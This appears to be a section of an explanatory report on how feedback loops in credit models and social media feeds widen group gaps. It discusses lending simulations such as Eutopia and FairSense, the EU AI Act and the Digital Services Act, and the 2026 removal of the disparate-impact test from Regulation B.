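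In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues simulated many rounds of lending. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that in those simulations, a lender following equal opportunity harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while a lender seeking only profit did not.

Palit and colleagues built a simulator, Eutopia, with 12,000 men and 12,000 women based on a real income data set. Repaying a loan makes a borrower wealthier. People apply more often when their group is wealthier or has recently received more approvals, so a group that is often refused gradually stops applying. The table compares a lender that seeks only profit with two that also have a fairness goal.

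| Fairness goal | Total profit | Final wealth gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 million | 1,181 |
| Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 7.44 million | 1,087 |
| Equal average wealth | 4.91 million | 47 |

With the second goal, the lender soon equalised approval rates, and the fairness penalty then had almost no effect. But men were wealthier from the start and applied more often, eventually submitting four times as many applications as women and receiving four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in each period peaked at 5 to 7 per cent and later fell to 1.8 per cent. The goal of equal wealth nearly closed the gap because the penalty continued for as long as the groups' wealth differed, but the lender lost about a third of its profit.

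To plan this far ahead, a lender needs to know how loans and refusals change people's finances and their willingness to apply again. The results in the table come from a learning method that accounts for the population's response. Palit and colleagues also gave the equal-wealth goal to a standard method that doesn't. It overcorrected, making women's wealth grow five times as fast as men's, and left an average gap of 745 and a profit of only 0.37 million. The researchers trained both methods on 200,000 rounds of simulated lending before the main test. A real lender couldn't learn by trial and error on that scale without harming many borrowers.

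### Testing a lender on simulated people

Existing data can't easily replace this practice. Palit and colleagues note that no standard credit data set follows the same people through repeated dealings with a lender whose policy changes. The usual data sets are snapshots of lending under one approval rule. To collect better data, researchers might have to apply rules that they expect to harm some real applicants.

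*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) deals with this uncertainty by testing many sets of assumptions instead of choosing one. It simulates a lending system in 768 configurations, which combine two approval rules with different costs of default and different effects on credit scores. Depending on the configuration, repayment adds 8 to 20 points to a score and default removes 16 to 40. The study then measures how much the gap in approval rates between Black and White applicants grows.

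The choice of approval rule, either profit-seeking or equal opportunity, accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation in the results. The cost of a default to the lender, and its interaction with the approval rule, accounted for another 17 per cent. The size of the score changes made little difference. An engineer choosing between these two rules may therefore not need to know exactly how much a default lowers a score, if the true figure is within the range tested and the rest of the model is realistic.

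The approval gap grew less when the lender sought only profit. But this measure counts only the gap's growth, so it can favour a rule whose gap is wider throughout. For example, a rule whose gap grows from 30 to 31 points scores better than one whose gap grows from 5 to 15.

In Eutopia, by contrast, the profit-seeking lender left a slightly larger wealth gap than the one following equal opportunity. The two simulators measure different gaps and treat defaults differently. A default lowers the borrower's credit score in FairSense but doesn't reduce the borrower's wealth in Eutopia. Extra loans in Eutopia can therefore help borrowers but never make them poorer, which favours lenders that approve more people. If defaults made people poorer, a lender aiming for equal wealth might have to be much more selective, and Palit's comparison of the fairness goals could change.

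She and her colleagues did not check their predictions against real lending. A full check would mean trying every configuration on real people, which they consider ethically questionable. They note that their results agree with earlier models, including the one by Liu's team. But they used the same credit data as Liu's team and took their assumptions about borrowers from that earlier research, so the agreement is weak evidence that the predictions are right.

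Even an unrealistic simulator can disprove the claim that a rule fair in every round must stay fair in the long run, because one counterexample is enough. But it can't predict how large a real lender's approval gap will be in five years unless its assumptions about borrowers are accurate. One group of researchers suggests checking those assumptions after launch by comparing the simulator's predictions with real outcomes. If refused applicants stopped applying twice as fast as predicted, for instance, the lender could correct the simulator and reconsider its policy. Keeping these records each time the policy changed would also start to build the kind of data set that researchers lack.

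## What the law requires of feeds and credit models

Most laws that govern lending and online platforms deal with feedback loops only indirectly. They set rules for how lenders treat applicants or require platforms to assess the risks of their services. One provision of the European Union's AI Act mentions feedback loops explicitly, but it applies to credit models that keep learning and generally not to feeds.

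### The AI Act's duty on feedback loops

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include systems used to assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the full text of Article 15(4), which requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch to remove or minimise the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and to take appropriate measures against any such feedback loops.

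Suppose a credit model updates itself every month from the lender's newest repayment records. It wrongly refuses many people from one group and keeps refusing them because it gets no repayment records from them. The wording fits this case well. It also seems to cover a model that charges a borrower too much, causes her to default and then learns from the default. It is less clear whether the wording applies if the default leads a second lender to refuse her, because the first model's output has then influenced another company's system.

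A lender might also avoid the duty by freezing its model and having engineers train a replacement once a year. The same feedback loop can run from one version to the next, but the lender could argue that no version learned anything after launch. Article 10 partly covers this case because it applies whether or not the model keeps learning. It requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

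Article 15 doesn't specify how to measure a feedback loop or how much feedback is acceptable. Developers must declare their system's accuracy, but the article doesn't specify which people to test it on. Testing a credit model only on accepted borrowers can greatly overstate its accuracy. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the article and interpret robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. A loop may not look like a disruption, because when a low credit score causes defaults, the score can appear to separate good and bad borrowers better than before.

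Lenders don't have to comply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, had postponed the duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. From then on, regulators could ask a developer how its model's refusals had affected its training data, but the public would not automatically see the answer.

Annex III does not list ordinary social media recommenders. It does list systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but a company that designs a feed to maximise engagement can say it has no such intention, even if the feed has that effect.

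### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

The EU regulates feeds mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require the companies that run these platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and to reduce those risks. The risks include harm to public debate and elections, and companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute to them.

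These articles don't mention retraining, but a loop that pushed political opinion to extremes could count as a systemic risk. But the company makes the assessment itself and may choose a method that misses the loop. For example, comparing its ranked feed with a chronological one won't show how ranking has already changed what people post and whom they follow.

Article 38 requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A user who chooses this version stops the feed from adapting to her reactions. But she still reads posts by people who have learned to write for the ranked feed, and Gauthier's results on X suggest she would keep following accounts the algorithm had introduced to her. If 5 per cent of users switched, the platform could keep training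 its main model on the other 95 per cent.

Article 40 lets researchers approved by a national regulator request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks, which could reveal more about feedback loops. They could request records of what the platform recommended, what users chose and when the platform retrained its model, then check whether the feed became narrower or more hostile after each retraining. A platform can object that a request would expose confidential information. Even complete logs would not show whether users' opinions had changed, so researchers would still need surveys.

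In December 2025, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In January 2026, it extended an investigation of X to cover the risks of the platform's recommender system, including the switch to one based on its language model, Grok. In February, it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommender, broke the law. The TikTok case concerns compulsive use, not political opinion, but a finding against the recommender could still force TikTok to change how the system learns from users' reactions.

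### Neutral rules with unequal effects

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, the main American law on credit discrimination, forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. Regulation B sets out the details. The Act doesn't mention feedback loops, and some of its duties concern a single decision. For example, a lender must tell applicants what it has decided, but a refused applicant won't learn from this that the model has hardly any repayment records for people like her.

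American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. In disparate treatment, a lender deliberately treats people differently because of a protected characteristic. In disparate impact, a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Under the disparate impact test that Regulation B described until 2026, a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

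Suppose a model approves 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 40 per cent from another. The lender can defend the model by showing that it predicts default. But if another model predicts default just as well and approves 60 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second, the lender may have to use that one instead.

This test matters for models that don't use race as an input. Such a model can still produce a racial gap, whether or not it infers race from other facts, and even if nobody at the lender intended it. The test can also cover a gap caused by a feedback loop, since the applicant doesn't have to prove where the gap came from. But a loop can help the lender's defence. If high interest rates have pushed many people in one group into default, the group's records will show a real difference in risk, and a model that uses those records will predict well.

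### The 2026 rewriting of Regulation B

On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, published a rule that removes this test. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Act does not provide for an "effects test". A lender that uses neutral criteria now breaks the regulation only if they act as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them intending to help or harm people on that basis. A lender that adds postcodes to its model to exclude Black applicants is still discriminating, but on the Bureau's reading, a lender whose model picks up race from postcodes unintentionally is not. Feedback loops can also widen gaps unintentionally, so the new standard will rarely cover them.

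The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal without substantial changes. It argues mainly from the Act's wording. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under other laws, it relied on phrases about the effects of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for instance, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit law has no such phrase, and the Bureau says that earlier regulators based the disparate-impact test only on congressional committee reports.

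The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the credit law does refer to effects, because it forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race. The Supreme Court used those words in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and the complaint says Congress modelled the credit law on that decision. The Bureau replies that the Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" without distinguishing them. The complaint also points out that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination.

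The Bureau has a harder time explaining a 2015 Supreme Court decision that allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act, even though that section, like the credit law, has no phrase about effects. The Bureau answers that the section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, an exemption that would be pointless if the section covered only deliberate discrimination. It finds no similar exemption in the credit law.

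The Bureau also argues that lenders that fear a disparate-impact claim may consider race or sex when they design their policies, which the law is meant to prevent, or may avoid new methods. It adds that such claims could burden developers and users of AI and so hinder models that might expand access to credit. Critics reply that intent is especially hard to prove when software makes the decision. The National Fair Housing Alliance warns that a modeller's choice of data can "bake in" earlier discrimination. Research on lending gaps doesn't settle the dispute, because automation narrowed the gaps in some studies and widened them in others.

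One surviving part of the regulation does require lenders to retest some models. A lender may use an applicant's age in a scoring system only if it retests the system often enough to keep it statistically sound. The official commentary suggests that the lender look at how many borrowers at each score fall behind, though this covers only the loans it made. It also suggests comparing recent applicants with the ones the lender first tested the system on, which might reveal that some kinds of people have stopped applying. Neither check requires the lender to compare racial groups.

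### What other laws still cover

Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. For other loans, such claims now depend largely on state law, unless a court rejects the Bureau's reading of the credit law. In July 2025, for example, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a case brought by the Massachusetts attorney general. She alleged that its model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at each applicant's college. A model like this judges applicants partly by how earlier students at their college repaid their loans, so it could pass the effects of old lending decisions on to new borrowers.

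*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026.

### Two lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two companies that help lenders test for discrimination sued the Bureau in Washington on 27 May 2026. They also object to the 32-day comment period and argue that the Bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, holds his post unlawfully. The two companies have a financial interest in the outcome, since they say they have already lost work because of the rule.

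A second group sued in Massachusetts on 29 October. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), the plaintiffs are the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community developers. Like the first group, they also challenge the narrowing of a ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers only words and images that would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. The plaintiffs say that the old ban stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when opening branches or advertising. This could matter for feedback loops, because a lender's data leaves out people who never apply.

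The new rule has been in force since 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that the plaintiffs in the first case didn't ask the judge to suspend it while she considers their arguments. Her schedule for written arguments runs until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the case will eventually reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority may well agree with the Bureau.

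### Lending to people the model would refuse

Both lawsuits also challenge new limits on special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders offer credit to groups that would otherwise struggle to get it. These programmes can weaken a feedback loop because they produce repayment records for people the lender would normally refuse.

For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may use other protected characteristics, such as religion, only with evidence that each borrower would otherwise have gone without the loan because of that characteristic. This is awkward for a lender to prove, since refusing someone for that reason is normally illegal.

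Regulators have also withdrawn their earlier advice on the programmes. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the Bureau dropped a 2020 advisory opinion that had explained how to set them up. In August 2026, seven federal agencies rescinded 2022 guidance that had encouraged lenders to offer them, according to *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026).

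Lenders can still learn about people they usually refuse without selecting them by race or sex. The Bureau's commentary gives the example of a new product for people with little experience of credit, who would include many applicants with thin files. The new wording also does not appear to stop a lender from approving a random sample of the applicants its model would refuse, because random selection ignores group membership.

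### Less reason to look for gaps

When Regulation B included the effects test, lenders had a legal reason to estimate their applicants' race, compare approval rates and search for fairer models. Some lenders asked the Bureau to confirm that they could keep estimating race for these checks, but it declined, partly because it thought the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Mortgage lenders and lenders in states with their own disparate-impact laws still have a reason to test, but others may stop.

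A second Bureau rule narrows the data that lenders must collect on small-business lending (KPMG, 2026), so researchers will also get less information than earlier rules would have provided. Lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply. The data cover applications and lenders' decisions but not later repayment, so even with the fuller version, researchers could have found gaps but not determined whether a feedback loop had caused them.

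A disparate-impact case against a lender could reveal more, because the applicant's lawyers can demand internal documents, perhaps including old versions of the model and the data used to train them. The judge in the first lawsuit against the Bureau will instead rely mainly on the official record of how the Bureau made the rule, which contains no lender's model.
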